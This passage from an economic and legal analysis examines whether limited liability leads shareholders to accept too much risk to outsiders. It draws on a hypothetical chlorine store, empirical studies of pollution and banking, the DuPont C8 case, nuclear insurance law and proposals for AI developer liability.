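Shareholders disregard outsiders' benefits as well as the harm the company cannot pay for. To see when one outweighs the other, it helps to use odds, meaning the chance of an accident divided by the chance of no accident. Shareholders will accept odds of up to G/A, while the social limit is (G + B)/D. The two are equal when

B = G(D − A)/A

For the chlorine store this is $100 million × 49, or the $4.9 billion given earlier. If the benefit to outsiders were instead $10 billion, perhaps because the city has no other way to disinfect its water, the social threshold would be 16.8 per cent. With a 12 per cent chance of a release, building the store would on average be worth about $2.9 billion to everyone combined, but the shareholders would lose an average of $32 million and would refuse. Many people would be glad of the refusal, given a 12 per cent chance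 of killing 5,000 people, but anyone who accepts the calculation has to call the refusal a mistake.

Outsiders could plausibly gain close to 49 times the profit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured only about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations. If the store were typical in that respect, outsiders would gain about $4.4 billion and the social threshold would be 8.3 per cent, not far below the shareholders' 9.1 per cent. But his figure is an average for new technology, and chlorine is an old product. If another company would supply the city at nearly the same price, the waterworks would lose little without this store, and B would be small. The company would then overstate B if it counted the full value of clean water as a benefit of its own store.

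When a company can pay for all the harm it might do, any benefit to outsiders makes its shareholders too cautious, because they bear the whole cost and receive only part of the gain. For example, lawsuits in the 1980s led several American manufacturers to stop selling whooping-cough vaccine, even though it prevented far more harm than it could have caused.

In a preliminary draft, Hou models a company that chooses both how careful to be and how much to produce. If the company is liable for all harm, it takes proper care, but its higher costs lead it to produce too little. Cambridge Judge Business School, in a summary of the work, adds that liability can even hold up a valuable project. Limited liability leads to more output and less care, which Hou finds is better when outsiders benefit enough. This argument weakens as competition grows, because rivals keep the industry's total output close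 to the right level whatever one company does. Hou therefore favours protecting natural monopolies from full liability, but not companies in industries that are easy to enter.

Shareholders who are too reluctant to build the chlorine store may still spend too little on making it safe. Even if outsiders gain $10 billion from the store, cutting the chance of a release by a tenth of a percentage point is worth only $1.1 million to the shareholders, compared with about $60 million to everyone together. If the city persuaded the company to build with a subsidy, it would still have to make sure the company bought the valve.

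## Do companies take more risk when outsiders bear the losses?

The formulas predict that a company will spend too little on safety when its neighbours could lose more than it can pay. But real companies also face lawsuits, inspectors and journalists, and their managers may not want to hurt anyone. Economists disagree about how well these restraints work. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of leading financial economists in which 30 per cent said that maximising profit creates significant negative externalities and 47 per cent said it does not.

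To test the prediction, a researcher needs to compare companies that are alike except in how much of a loss their owners would bear. Such comparisons are hard to find, because companies usually choose their own legal structure and debts, and reckless companies may choose differently from careful ones. Most of the useful evidence comes from studies of pollution, where the outsiders are mainly neighbours, and of banking, where they are mainly taxpayers.

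### The Bestfoods ruling

Superfund, the American law on toxic sites, lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) charge the cost of a clean-up to whoever owned or operated the site. Clean-ups cost $43 million on average. If a chemical group puts a dirty plant into a subsidiary (a separate company that it owns), limited liability protects the parent company, as the subsidiary's shareholder, when the subsidiary goes bankrupt.

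Until 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about how far this protection went. In some regions, a parent had to pay to clean up a bankrupt subsidiary's site if it controlled the subsidiary, or even if it could have. In others, it had to pay only if it had abused the corporate form, such as through fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. Since then, a parent that has not abused the corporate form has had to pay only if it operated the polluting plant itself. The ruling therefore gave more protection to parents with plants in the first group of regions and changed little elsewhere.

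Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the ruling as a natural experiment. They took plants' reports to the EPA from 1994 to 2003, covering 6,953 parent companies with about three plants each, and compared how pollution changed where parents had gained protection and where they had not. They mainly compared plants of the same parent in the same year. If a parent had one plant in Pennsylvania, where its protection improved, and another in Ohio, where it did not, anything that affected the whole company would affect both plants. They concentrated on ground pollution, such as waste in landfills, because Superfund mostly covers that kind.

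In the five years after the ruling, ground pollution rose by 5 to 9 per cent at the affected plants relative to the others. The rise was about 17 per cent at plants whose parent companies were listed on the stock market. Plants with no parent company, which the ruling did not affect, showed no increase. A local boom or a change in public attitudes would probably have affected those plants too, so neither is likely to explain the rise.

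The affected plants became 15 to 17 per cent less likely to report investing in cleaner production, such as better equipment or chemical processes. They did not produce noticeably more or employ more people, so there is no sign here of the extra output on which Hou's case for limited liability depends.

The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers. This would be expected if limited liability was the cause, because a parent needs that protection only when its subsidiary cannot pay. The increase was also larger where the parent was close to financial distress or where executives' pay rose with the volatility of the share price. Akey and Appel advise caution about these results because the affected and unaffected plants within these smaller groups also differed in other ways.

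The direction of the effect Akey and Appel found is more believable than its size. About 85 per cent of the plants' records show no ground pollution, so they added one to the number of pounds and took the logarithm. Their 5 to 9 per cent is the increase relative to the average of that logarithm, not the percentage increase in pounds of waste. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and count-like) data in finance*, show that estimates made this way have no natural interpretation and can even have the wrong sign. They re-ran several published studies and found that the conclusions could depend heavily on the statistical model. However, Akey and Appel got similar results when they added 1,000 pounds instead of one. They also found an increase when they looked only at plants that had already been polluting the ground, and when they measured ground pollution as a share of each plant's total.

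Another weakness is that companies report their own emissions, though an EPA audit found that their figures were within 3 per cent of its surveyors' in most industries. The comparison also rests on only eleven court regions, so some other change that affected the same regions after 1998 could produce a false result. Leaving out any one region made no real difference to the result.

Limited liability may also have a larger effect than the ruling shows, because the ruling changed only part of the law. Subsidiaries still had to pay for their own clean-ups while they had the money, and other rules still applied to working sites. But the shareholder here is a parent company, which appoints the subsidiary's directors and approves its spending. Someone who holds a few shares through a pension fund has no such control, so the study is better evidence about owners who control a business than about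 those who only invest in one.

Limited liability gives shareholders a reason to accept more harm to others, but not all of them act on it. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2019) found that companies targeted by environmental activist investors cut their toxic releases, mostly by spending more on pollution control.

### DuPont's incinerator

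The Bestfoods study covers thousands of plants but cannot show what anyone was thinking. The best source for that is the DuPont case. DuPont used a chemical called C8, or PFOA, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia, and lawsuits later made thousands of its internal documents public. By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that the chemical enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that it builds up in the body. In 1984, employees quietly collected tap water from the surrounding area and found C8 in it.

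In May that year, DuPont's executives met to decide whether to stop using C8, continue and build an incinerator to reduce the emissions, or continue without one. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop. They decided to continue without the incinerator, and the company later more than doubled its production.

Shapira and Zingales argued in a 2017 working paper that this decision may have been best for shareholders, and their 2026 version gives the full calculation. They converted all amounts to their 1984 value, since a dollar due in 30 years is worth much less than a dollar today.

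| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profit from using C8 | About $1.1 billion |
| Cost of the incinerator | $18.8 million |
| DuPont's legal bill up to 2017 | About $100 million |
| Harm to nearby residents' health | $369 million |

The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. The total would have been $18.8 million if it ran forever, or about $15 million if DuPont had shut it down in 2013, when the company stopped using C8.

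The estimate of harm is deliberately low. It covers only the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts and only the six diseases that an independent scientific panel linked to C8. It includes, for example, 21 extra cases of kidney cancer for each year of exposure. It leaves out environmental damage and the suffering of people who survived. Even by this estimate, the incinerator would have been worth building if it had prevented about a twentieth of the harm.

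DuPont's shareholders stood to gain from the incinerator only if it cost less than the legal bill they could expect without it. The company's largest payment, $670 million to settle about 3,500 lawsuits, came in 2017. Discounted at the 1984 interest rate of 9.8 per cent, that was worth only about $31 million when the executives met. With a total legal bill worth about $100 million, the incinerator would pay for itself only if the chance of being caught was above 19 per cent ($18.8 million/$100 million). Later payments hardly change this. Another $1 billion paid in 2025 would be worth about $22 million in 1984 and would lower the break-even chance to about 15 per cent.

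This calculation assumes that the incinerator would have saved DuPont the entire legal bill. If it had saved only half, the break-even chance would double to 38 per cent, which makes polluting look even better for shareholders. The calculation also leaves out damage to the company's reputation, which would make polluting look worse. Shapira and Zingales doubt that the risk to its reputation worried the executives much. By the time the story came out, some of those involved in the 1980s had died or retired, and the rest got through the scandal without being mentioned in the press.

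Shapira and Zingales argue that the executives probably thought the chance of being caught was below 19 per cent, because DuPont's eventual exposure depended on four unlikely events. A farming family whose cattle had died used a family connection to find an expert lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. DuPont's own lawyers had written candid emails without realising that they might have to hand them over. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The residents' lawyers then spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people. If each event had a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all four happening would be about 6 per cent.

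That argument is weaker than the rest of the paper, because it estimates only the chance that DuPont would be caught in this particular way. It might have been caught in another way, for instance if its supplier, 3M, had published what it knew. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the EPA offered companies reduced penalties for reporting chemical risks they had kept to themselves. The agency received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. An executive in 1984 therefore had good reason to think regulators would not find out.

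It is less clear that anyone at DuPont weighed the matter this way. Shapira and Zingales found no clear evidence that senior executives consciously decided to harm people. The memo of the 1984 meeting even recorded a consensus that long-term exposure to low levels of C8 was not a health hazard, although it left out important findings. But the executives also avoided learning more. When DuPont's scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of exposure, the executives eventually refused and decided to "do the study after we are sued".

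DuPont was more careful with its workers than with its neighbours. In 1981, after 3M reported birth defects in rats, DuPont monitored seven pregnant workers, found that two of the babies had defects of the eyes and nostrils, and moved women out of the C8 unit. By 1984 it had also set strict exposure limits for employees, and the executives heard at the meeting that exposure was below those limits. The memo contains no similar assurance about residents, and the company told neither them nor the authorities what it had found. Workers may have been exposed to more C8, which could explain part of the difference. But they could also ask questions or quit, while the residents did not know that the chemical existed.

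DuPont's shareholders gained from secrecy and delay, which let the company keep the profits for three decades before paying most of the bill. Limited liability did not protect them, because the company had enough money to pay. DuPont has since spun off the business that used C8 as a separate company, so limited liability may matter more to future claimants. A single case can't show how often companies behave this way, but Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because its reputation made it an unlikely offender. If its executives could make this choice, those of a less respected company presumably could too.

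### Banks and taxpayers

Banking is a harder case because most of a bank's losses first fall on people who have a contract with it. A bank borrows nearly all the money it lends, much of it from depositors. Other lenders would demand more interest from a risky bank, but insured depositors have little reason to, since they will get their money back even if it fails. Large lenders may not demand more either if they expect the government to rescue the bank.

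Suppose a bank has $5 billion of its own capital and $95 billion of borrowed money, and it loses $15 billion on bad property loans. The shareholders lose $5 billion. If the state protects everyone who lent to the bank, the state must pay the other $10 billion. Banks usually pay premiums for deposit insurance, but a serious crisis can cost more than the insurance fund holds, and taxpayers then cover the rest. The taxpayers are third parties because they never agreed with the bank on how much risk it could take or what it would pay them for bearing it.

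If shareholders gain when outsiders bear the losses, banks whose boards best serve shareholders should take more risk. *The credit crisis around the globe* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2012) compared large banks in many countries between July 2007 and December 2008. Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards, judged by standard measures such as the independence of their directors, had worse share returns than other banks during the crisis, and they had been no less risky before the crisis.

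This evidence fits poorly with the claim that shareholders profit at other people's expense, because the loss it measures fell on the shareholders. The boards may have taken a gamble that was worth taking for shareholders but turned out badly, or they may have misjudged the housing market. Comparing share returns cannot distinguish between these explanations. Boards were also not randomly assigned to banks, so investors who wanted more risk may have chosen both the board and the strategy.

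*Corporate governance of banks and financial stability* (Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues, 2018) came closer to testing whether taxpayers' support was the reason. It also found that shareholder-friendly governance went with more risk, both to the bank itself and to the financial system. The link was stronger for larger banks and in countries whose governments protected banks more generously. Shareholders in those banks have the most to gain from shifting losses to taxpayers, and bad judgement alone would not obviously produce the same pattern. The study also compared banks with non-financial companies and looked at what happened after a change in governance rules that the banks had not chosen. Countries with generous protection differ in many other ways, though, so this evidence supports the explanation without proving it.

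A cleaner comparison comes from New England in the 1860s and 1870s, when a banker could lose his own property if his bank failed. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studied the effect of new laws that protected a married woman's property from her husband's creditors. The laws applied only to couples who married after the laws took effect, so a banker who had married earlier could lose his wife's money as well as his own, unlike an equally rich banker in the same state who married later.

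Banks run by the men with more protection borrowed more relative to their capital. They were also more likely to break lending rules and to keep renewing loans that borrowers could not repay, and they lost more capital and deposits in the depression that began in 1873. The effect was strongest where the wife was rich compared with her husband, as one would expect if the protection caused it. Men who married later also tended to be younger, but youth alone would not explain why the wife's wealth mattered. Counties whose bankers had more protection did not see more investment, so, as with Bestfoods, there was no sign of a wider benefit.

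The United States had no federal deposit insurance at the time, so these losses fell on depositors and other creditors instead of taxpayers. The protected people were managers, though many also held shares in their banks. The study is good evidence that bankers take more risk when they personally have less to lose, but it provides little evidence about investors who only own shares.

### Are uncompensated victims rare?

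Schley (2020), in *Is Owning Stock an Abnormally Dangerous Activity?*, argues that limited liability is a "phantom problem", because if it were really so dangerous, there would be many victims who never received compensation. He thinks insurers, lenders, directors and officers prevent the danger. They all want the company to be able to pay its debts, and their efforts also protect anyone it might injure. As evidence he cites California, where shareholders were personally liable for part of a company's debts until 1931. Share prices did not rise when the state introduced limited liability, although they should have if shareholders could now pass costs to others.

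Schley is right that lenders can restrain a company. Akey and Appel acknowledge that studies of risk-shifting have reached conflicting results. In one study they cite, *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (2016), Erik Gilje found that companies reduced the risk of their investments as they approached financial distress, the opposite of what Jensen and Meckling's model predicts. But his finding concerns risks that matter to lenders. A company can release C8 into a river without endangering its lender, provided that nobody sues before it repays the loan.

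The Californian result is hard to interpret because it concerns share prices in general, and most companies never come near injuring more people than they can compensate. Limited liability could greatly benefit a few dangerous companies without noticeably changing the average. Akey and Appel looked at share prices around the Bestfoods case and found that parent companies with more of their plants in the affected regions gained roughly 1 per cent more than other parents in the days after the Supreme Court heard the arguments. This suggests that investors valued the protection. However, there was no clear gain over the shortest period they tested, or when the court announced its decision, so this evidence is not strong either.

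Some of the victims Schley asks about are easy to find, such as the asbestos claimants who received about a twentieth of what Johns-Manville owed them. Hou dates the first warnings about asbestos and lung disease to 1906, though the manufacturer claimed not to have known of the danger until 1964. Lyondell, Asarco and Chemtura went bankrupt facing clean-up claims of $4.8 billion, $3.6 billion and $2.1 billion respectively, and Akey and Appel report that the EPA recovered only a fraction in each case. A search for uncompensated injured people would miss the taxpayers who now fund Superfund clean-ups when the polluter cannot pay or is unknown.

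Such bankruptcies may well be uncommon. In Akey and Appel's data, only about 0.2 per cent of plants went out of business in a given year, and the increase they found after Bestfoods was too uncertain to count as evidence. But a few very large failures can leave many people without compensation.

Victims are also hard to count if they don't know what has happened to them. When farmers near DuPont's plant complained that their cattle were dying, local regulators told them they were not looking after the animals properly. A search for uncompensated victims of the chemical C8 in 1995 would have found none, although DuPont had been releasing it for more than 40 years. DuPont eventually paid many of them, so they are not victims of limited liability, but their case shows that having no known victims is poor evidence that nobody was harmed.

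Schley argues on theoretical grounds that directors and officers control whether a company has enough capital to pay its debts, and that shareholders should be liable only if they take over that control and fail to use reasonable care. This is a reasonable defence for small investors, but a much weaker one for a parent company that decides how much money its subsidiary has.

A deeper problem with judging risk by the number of victims is that it misses bad gambles that happen to harm no one. If 20 companies each built a chlorine store like the one described earlier, with a 5 per cent chance of a release that would kill 5,000 people, on average one store would have a release. The other 19 would have no victims, even though building each of them was just as bad a gamble.

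### Disasters that have not happened

Accident records are least informative about the rarest disasters. The chlorine works had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major release each year without the shut-off valve, and a 1 in 10,000 chance with it. Its chance of running for 20 years without a major release would be 98 per cent without the valve and 99.8 per cent with it, so a clean 20-year record would be almost no evidence of whether the board had bought the valve.

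Records from a whole industry are more useful. If 200 similar plants ran for 20 years without valves, one would expect four major releases, compared with 0.4 if all of them had valves. But this comparison is reliable only if the plants are alike and the technology changes little. A company using a new technology may have no comparable record. Even an old industry will probably never have had a disaster that might occur once in 10,000 years across all its sites.

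Researchers can study precautions instead of deaths, as Akey and Appel did when they looked at investment in cleaner production. They can then detect that a company has become less careful even if no one has died, but they cannot tell how much more likely a disaster has become unless they already know how well the precautions work.

The findings on pollution may not apply to much larger disasters. The plants in the Bestfoods study released waste year after year, under rules that still restrained them, and most could pay for much of the damage. If a disaster would bankrupt the company many times over, the formulas imply that shareholders would ignore most of the harm, so their incentives might be worse than anything in these studies. However, managers might be more careful about an accident that could kill them or send them to prison than about slow contamination that nobody will trace to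 them. We can't tell from these studies which effect would be stronger.

Of the events these studies cover, the banking crisis is the closest to a rare, large-scale disaster. Beltratti and Stulz found that the banks with the best share returns in 2006 did especially badly once the crisis began. An investor who had judged those banks by their recent returns would have thought they were well managed.

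## Can liability and insurance make shareholders count the harm to others?

The shareholders of the American chlorine company accept too much risk because they would pay for only $1 billion of a possible $50 billion in harm. If they had to pay for all of it, the economic case for letting them set the limit would be strong. A company that expects to pay for every loss will build the store only if the gain justifies the danger, and it will buy any valve that prevents more harm than it costs. Its engineers also know the plant better than a regulator does. The law would not need to choose an acceptable probability, as long as it made sure that the company paid.

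### Pigou, Coase and Calabresi

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Pigou discussed railway engines whose sparks set fire to woods beside the line. A railway has too little reason to prevent such fires if the landowners bear the loss. Pigou recommended taxes on activities that harm outsiders and bounties for those that benefit them. If the chance of a release is 0.1 per cent, the expected harm from the chlorine store is $50 million. A tax of that size, in place of damages, would take half the profit, and the company would still build. At 1 per cent, the tax would be $500 million and the company would not build. It could afford either tax, but not $50 billion in damages. But the government has to know the chance of a release to set the tax, and the company would gain by understating it.

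Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining cost nothing, the two sides would agree on the best precautions, whichever side the law favoured. The better valve for the store costs $5 million and is worth $1.1 million to the shareholders and about $50 million to everyone else. If the company is free to do without it, a city of a million people could contribute $4 each, leaving the company to pay $1 million, which is less than the valve is worth to its shareholders. If the residents have a right to safety, the company must either buy the valve or pay them to go without it, and buying the valve is cheaper.

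Coase knew that bargaining is seldom free, and it usually fails when there are many victims. The residents would first have to learn about the tank and the valve. Each would then be tempted to let the neighbours pay, since the valve protects everyone. If the company needed every resident's consent, a single person could hold out for a very large payment. In *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, a well-known defence of the present law, Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) apply Coase's reasoning to lenders, workers and customers, but accept that it does not work for accident victims.

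When bargaining costs too much, a court can put the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) developed this idea, arguing that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. The company can fit a valve for $5 million, but the residents can protect themselves only by moving, so the company should bear the loss.

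The case for letting owners set the limit needs strict liability, under which the company owes damages however careful it was. Under negligence, it owes them only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a court considers a company careful if its store has the better valve. The company will buy the valve and then owe nothing after a release, so the shareholders would gain from building even if the chance of a release were 20 per cent. A court could prevent this by ruling that building near a city was itself careless, but courts more often examine how a company ran its plant than whether the plant should exist.

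### Harm that never reaches the company's accounts

Even strict liability fails if the company cannot pay, the judgment-proof problem Shavell described. Japanese law sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but the owner of the Fukushima plant could not pay for the 2011 accident, and the state had to rescue the company and take control of it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that injurers who expect not to be identified have the same weak incentive to take care as insolvent ones, because neither expects to pay in full.

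Courts could in principle correct for cases that victims cannot prove. If victims can prove only one case in four, a court could multiply the damages by four in the cases they win. But the chlorine company would then owe $200 billion, and it cannot pay even the original $50 billion.

When a harm takes years to appear, the company may have dissolved before anyone falls ill. Asbestos can take decades to cause disease, but American states commonly let victims sue a company's former shareholders for only three to five years after it dissolves.

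A person who has died cannot receive compensation. Courts usually award the family its lost financial support, which may be very little if the victim was retired or had no dependants. English law adds a fixed sum for bereavement, which ministers set at £15,120 in 2020. Suppose American courts awarded $1 million for each death from the chlorine store instead of $10 million. A company that paid every award in full would count the harm as $5 billion, and its threshold would be 1.96 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent. The law could restore the incentive by making the company pay the other $9 million for each death to the state. Whether paying anyone could justify exposing the victims to the risk is a separate moral question.

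### Making shareholders pay the rest

If a company cannot pay for all the harm it causes, the law could make its shareholders pay the rest. In 1991 the law professors Hansmann and Kraakman proposed, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, that each shareholder should owe a percentage of the unpaid damages equal to the percentage of shares he or she holds. They give the example of a hotel fire that does $200 million more harm than the hotel company can pay for. An investor with 5 per cent of the shares would owe $10 million. Under the rule for most partnerships, which makes each partner liable for the whole debt, the same investor might owe all $200 million if the other owners could not pay.

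After a release from the chlorine store, the victims would still be owed $49 billion, or $49 for every dollar the company was worth. Someone with $10,000 of shares would owe $490,000. If all the shareholders could pay such sums, their threshold would fall from 9.1 to 0.2 per cent.

Shares change hands every day, so the law must also set the date on which shareholders become liable. If that were the date of a court's judgment, investors could sell to people with no money as soon as they heard of an accident. If it were the date of the harm, courts in asbestos cases would have to trace everyone who had owned shares over 10 or 20 years. Hansmann and Kraakman would use the earliest of three dates: when victims sue, when managers learn that lawsuits are very likely, or when the company dissolves without a successor. This is practical, but investors who sold before the danger came to light would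 keep their gains, which at a company like DuPont could include decades of profit.

Easterbrook and Fischel give several reasons to keep limited liability. Making shareholders pay might discourage useful investment more than it discourages harmful risk. Some shareholders would go bankrupt before paying, so some incentive to gamble would remain. Limited liability has also survived in large companies, although lenders and owners can easily contract around it. Lenders to small firms often do so by demanding personal guarantees. But its survival is evidence only that it suits the people who sign the contracts, and they did not include the residents of the city.

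Easterbrook and Fischel's best argument is that managers who fear losing their jobs in a bankruptcy may insure the company for more than it is worth. The insurer then charges for the risk and watches the company, much as a lender would. But they concede that policies exclude very large losses, and Hansmann and Kraakman found that ordinary cover was small. Aetna, a big American insurer, told Hansmann and Kraakman in 1990 that most of its policies for businesses outside the Fortune 500 paid at most $1 million per accident, and about a third paid only around $300,000.

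Few claims reached those limits, but that may not mean the cover was adequate. Hansmann and Kraakman warn that such records can mislead, because victims settle for what a company can pay. If a company with $3 billion does $10 billion of harm, its victims may accept $2.5 billion to avoid a trial. The company survives and no bankruptcy appears in the statistics, though $7.5 billion of harm goes uncompensated. This is another reason to doubt Schley's claim that uncompensated victims are rare.

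### Could the shareholders escape?

Grundfest (1992) argued in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* that shares in dangerous companies would move to people victims could not collect from. Foreign courts might refuse to make shareholders there pay, and small American shareholders might owe too little to be worth suing. A bank could set up a fund that held only the shares, or the company could raise money from bonds that behaved much like shares.

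Hansmann and Kraakman (1992) replied in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?* that courts could see through the funds and treat the disguised bonds as shares. They said federal law could bring all the claims before one court and make shareholders who refused to pay bear the cost of collection. They considered foreign owners the hardest problem. For dangerous industries, they suggested requiring that investors within reach of American courts hold perhaps 60 per cent of the shares, unless the company bought a great deal of insurance. They admitted that the 60 per cent figure was arbitrary.

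They also had a precedent in American banking. From the 1860s to the 1930s, shareholders in many banks could lose their investment and then owe up to the face value of their shares again, and courts easily stopped attempts to avoid paying. But this rule at most roughly doubled a shareholder's loss, and someone who might owe $49 for every dollar invested would try much harder to escape.

Shareholders who had to pay might still be unable to make the company safer. William Carney, in his FindLaw encyclopedia entry, doubts that thousands of scattered investors would supervise dangerous activities well. Someone with $10,000 of shares, for example, cannot inspect a company's tanks. Investors' fear of a large bill could still lower the share price and get the directors' attention, but only if they had some idea how likely a leak was.

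Other lawyers would therefore hold only controlling shareholders liable. *A Control-Based Approach to Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Mendelson, 2002) notes that a controlling shareholder can push cautious managers into taking more risk, and can often extract more than its proportion of the profits. A parent company that owns 60 per cent of a subsidiary might get 70 per cent of the benefit but pay for only 60 per cent of the harm. Mendelson would make any shareholder able to control the company liable for all the damages the company could not pay, and leave small investors protected. Her proposal fits the Bestfoods evidence, which concerned parent companies. She acknowledges that it could stop some useful projects that nobody will insure.

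LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, would hold liable whoever actually controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act, even if they owned no shares. Victims could usually collect through one lawsuit. Owners anywhere in the world would have to accept the authority of American courts, and those who left a judgment unpaid could no longer do business in the United States. This answers Grundfest well, but many listed companies have no controlling owner, and few controllers could pay $49 billion. LoPucki also cites an estimate that the risk limited liability shifts to others costs 20 per cent of GDP. That is probably too high, because Simkovic puts all known negative externalities at 5 to 20 per cent of GDP, and limited liability cannot cause all of them.

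### Paying before the accident

Charging companies for a risk in advance avoids having to collect the money after a disaster. Simkovic proposes a tax on limited liability, which companies could avoid by giving up that protection. Owners who thought their business was safe would do so, and those who feared large claims would pay the tax. If nearly all chlorine companies paid but few bakeries did, regulators would learn which industry to inspect and could raise the tax on chlorine next time. A company would have little reason to disguise its choice, because it would keep all the tax it saved, while its competitors would share the cost of any new regulation.

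The tax helps with the weakness of Pigou's tax, since the government does not need to know the risk at the start. But a company's choice to keep or give up limited liability reveals less about its risk if its owners can escape unlimited liability anyway. A company whose shareholders are poor or abroad could give up limited liability without exposing them to any real loss, and so appear safe. Rich owners might keep limited liability even for a fairly safe business.

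Under compulsory insurance, an insurer estimates the risk instead. With a 1 per cent chance of a release, full cover for the chlorine store would cost at least $500 million, and the company would not build it. Premiums also cover insurers' own costs, which took about a quarter of American premiums in the 1980s. At that rate, the store would pay for itself only if the chance of a release were below about 0.15 per cent, a slightly stricter limit than the 0.2 per cent under full liability.

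Easterbrook and Fischel point out that compulsory insurance can make a company either more or less careful. If the insurer inspects a company's valves and charges more for bad ones, the company will maintain them. If the insurer charges every company the same premium, an insured company has even less to lose from a release than an uninsured one.

The law must also require enough insurance. In a New York case from 1966, *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a taxi owner had divided his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. A pedestrian badly injured by one of the cabs sued the owner, but the court held that having so little insurance was not enough to make him personally liable. The problem continued. Che and Spier report that taxi and livery accidents in the city rose by 41 per cent in the 1990s, and that many victims, often bystanders, could not collect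 what courts had awarded them.

### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines compulsory insurance for American reactors with a cap on liability, in layers:

- Since 2024, the operator of a large reactor has had to buy $500 million of private cover for each site.
- If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors share the excess. Each can owe about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5 per cent surcharge, in instalments of up to about $25 million a year.
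- With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers come to about $16 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that, and Congress must decide whether to provide more.

In 2024, Congress extended the Act to 2065. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues observe in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the harm. Japan's government expects Fukushima to cost more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion.

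Compared with full liability, the Act subsidises nuclear power, because the operator's insurance need not cover the largest accidents. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy in 1990 at about $22 million a year for each reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected that to $2.3 million in 1998, and the Congressional Budget Office put it at $600,000 in 2008. Nobody has much data on accidents that large, so none of these figures is reliable.

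Whether the Act is a subsidy or a tax depends on what the law would otherwise be. Compared with ordinary limited liability, it can work more like a tax. Suppose a reactor belongs to a subsidiary with $1 billion in assets. Without the Act or other insurance, victims of an accident there could collect at most $1 billion. Under the Act, they can collect $16 billion from the industry, and every owner has to help pay for accidents at other companies' plants.

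The Act does much less to make the operator careful. Beyond its insurance, the owner of the failed reactor pays the same amount per reactor as the other owners. It would also lose a plant worth billions, which is a stronger reason for care, but that loss does not grow with the number of victims. The other owners have a reason to watch the operator because they share the bill. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. They did so partly because of the shared bill and partly because they feared that another accident would bring stricter regulation or closures.

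### When full liability is too strict

If outsiders would gain $900 million from the chlorine store, the social threshold is 1.96 per cent, so a threshold of 0.2 per cent is too strict. Under full liability, the shareholders would refuse to build at a risk of, for example, 1 per cent, although building would leave everyone together $490 million better off on average.

Charging the company for only a tenth of the harm would correct this, since it receives only a tenth of the benefit. So would charging it in full and paying it a $900 million bounty if the store operates without a release, as Pigou might have suggested. Both lead to the right decision about whether to build, but they affect safety very differently. The last column of the table shows how much shareholders would pay to cut the chance of a release by a tenth of a percentage point.

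| Rule | Shareholder threshold | Most they would pay for the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | 9.1% | $1.1 million |
| Full liability | 0.2% | $50.1 million |
| Liability for a tenth of the harm | 1.96% | $5.1 million |
| Full liability and a $900 million bounty | 1.96% | $51 million |

The valve is worth $51 million to everyone together, but a company liable for a tenth of the harm would not buy it for $20 million. An outside benefit is therefore a better reason to pay the company for the benefit than to excuse it from liability for the harm. Paying the bounty is difficult too, because somebody has to estimate the $900 million and find the money.

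The same dispute has arisen over AI. In *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?*, Nottingham describes two positions. One would spare developers expensive liability because they do not capture all the value they provide to society. The other would make developers pay for harm and would support innovation through government subsidies. Nottingham sees an advantage in the second approach, which puts a figure on both the liability and the subsidy.

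Developers probably capture only part of the benefit. Students use free chatbots, and a new drug found with an AI system would help patients who never paid the developer. But, as with the chlorine store, a developer adds little benefit if a competitor offers nearly the same product. Excusing developers from liability also helps the most dangerous ones most. If two companies provide equal benefits and one is ten times as likely to cause a disaster, the exemption is worth ten times as much to that company.

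### Liability for frontier AI

In the United States, victims of an AI accident would mostly have to rely on ordinary negligence law. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the rule for developers of the largest models. Kierans and colleagues think this law is stronger than it looks, because courts can find a company careless even if it did what its competitors do. In 1932, for example, a court faulted a tugboat owner for not providing working radios, though few tugs carried them. Voluntary AI safety standards might become evidence of reasonable care in the same way. The European Union planned a directive on AI liability but abandoned it in early 2025.

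The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has published a model bill that would go further and impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. A developer that let others download its AI model would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by any version of it. Businesses and people who use the models would be exempt, and developers could not shift liability to them by contract. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering an injury, which would help when harm is slow to appear.

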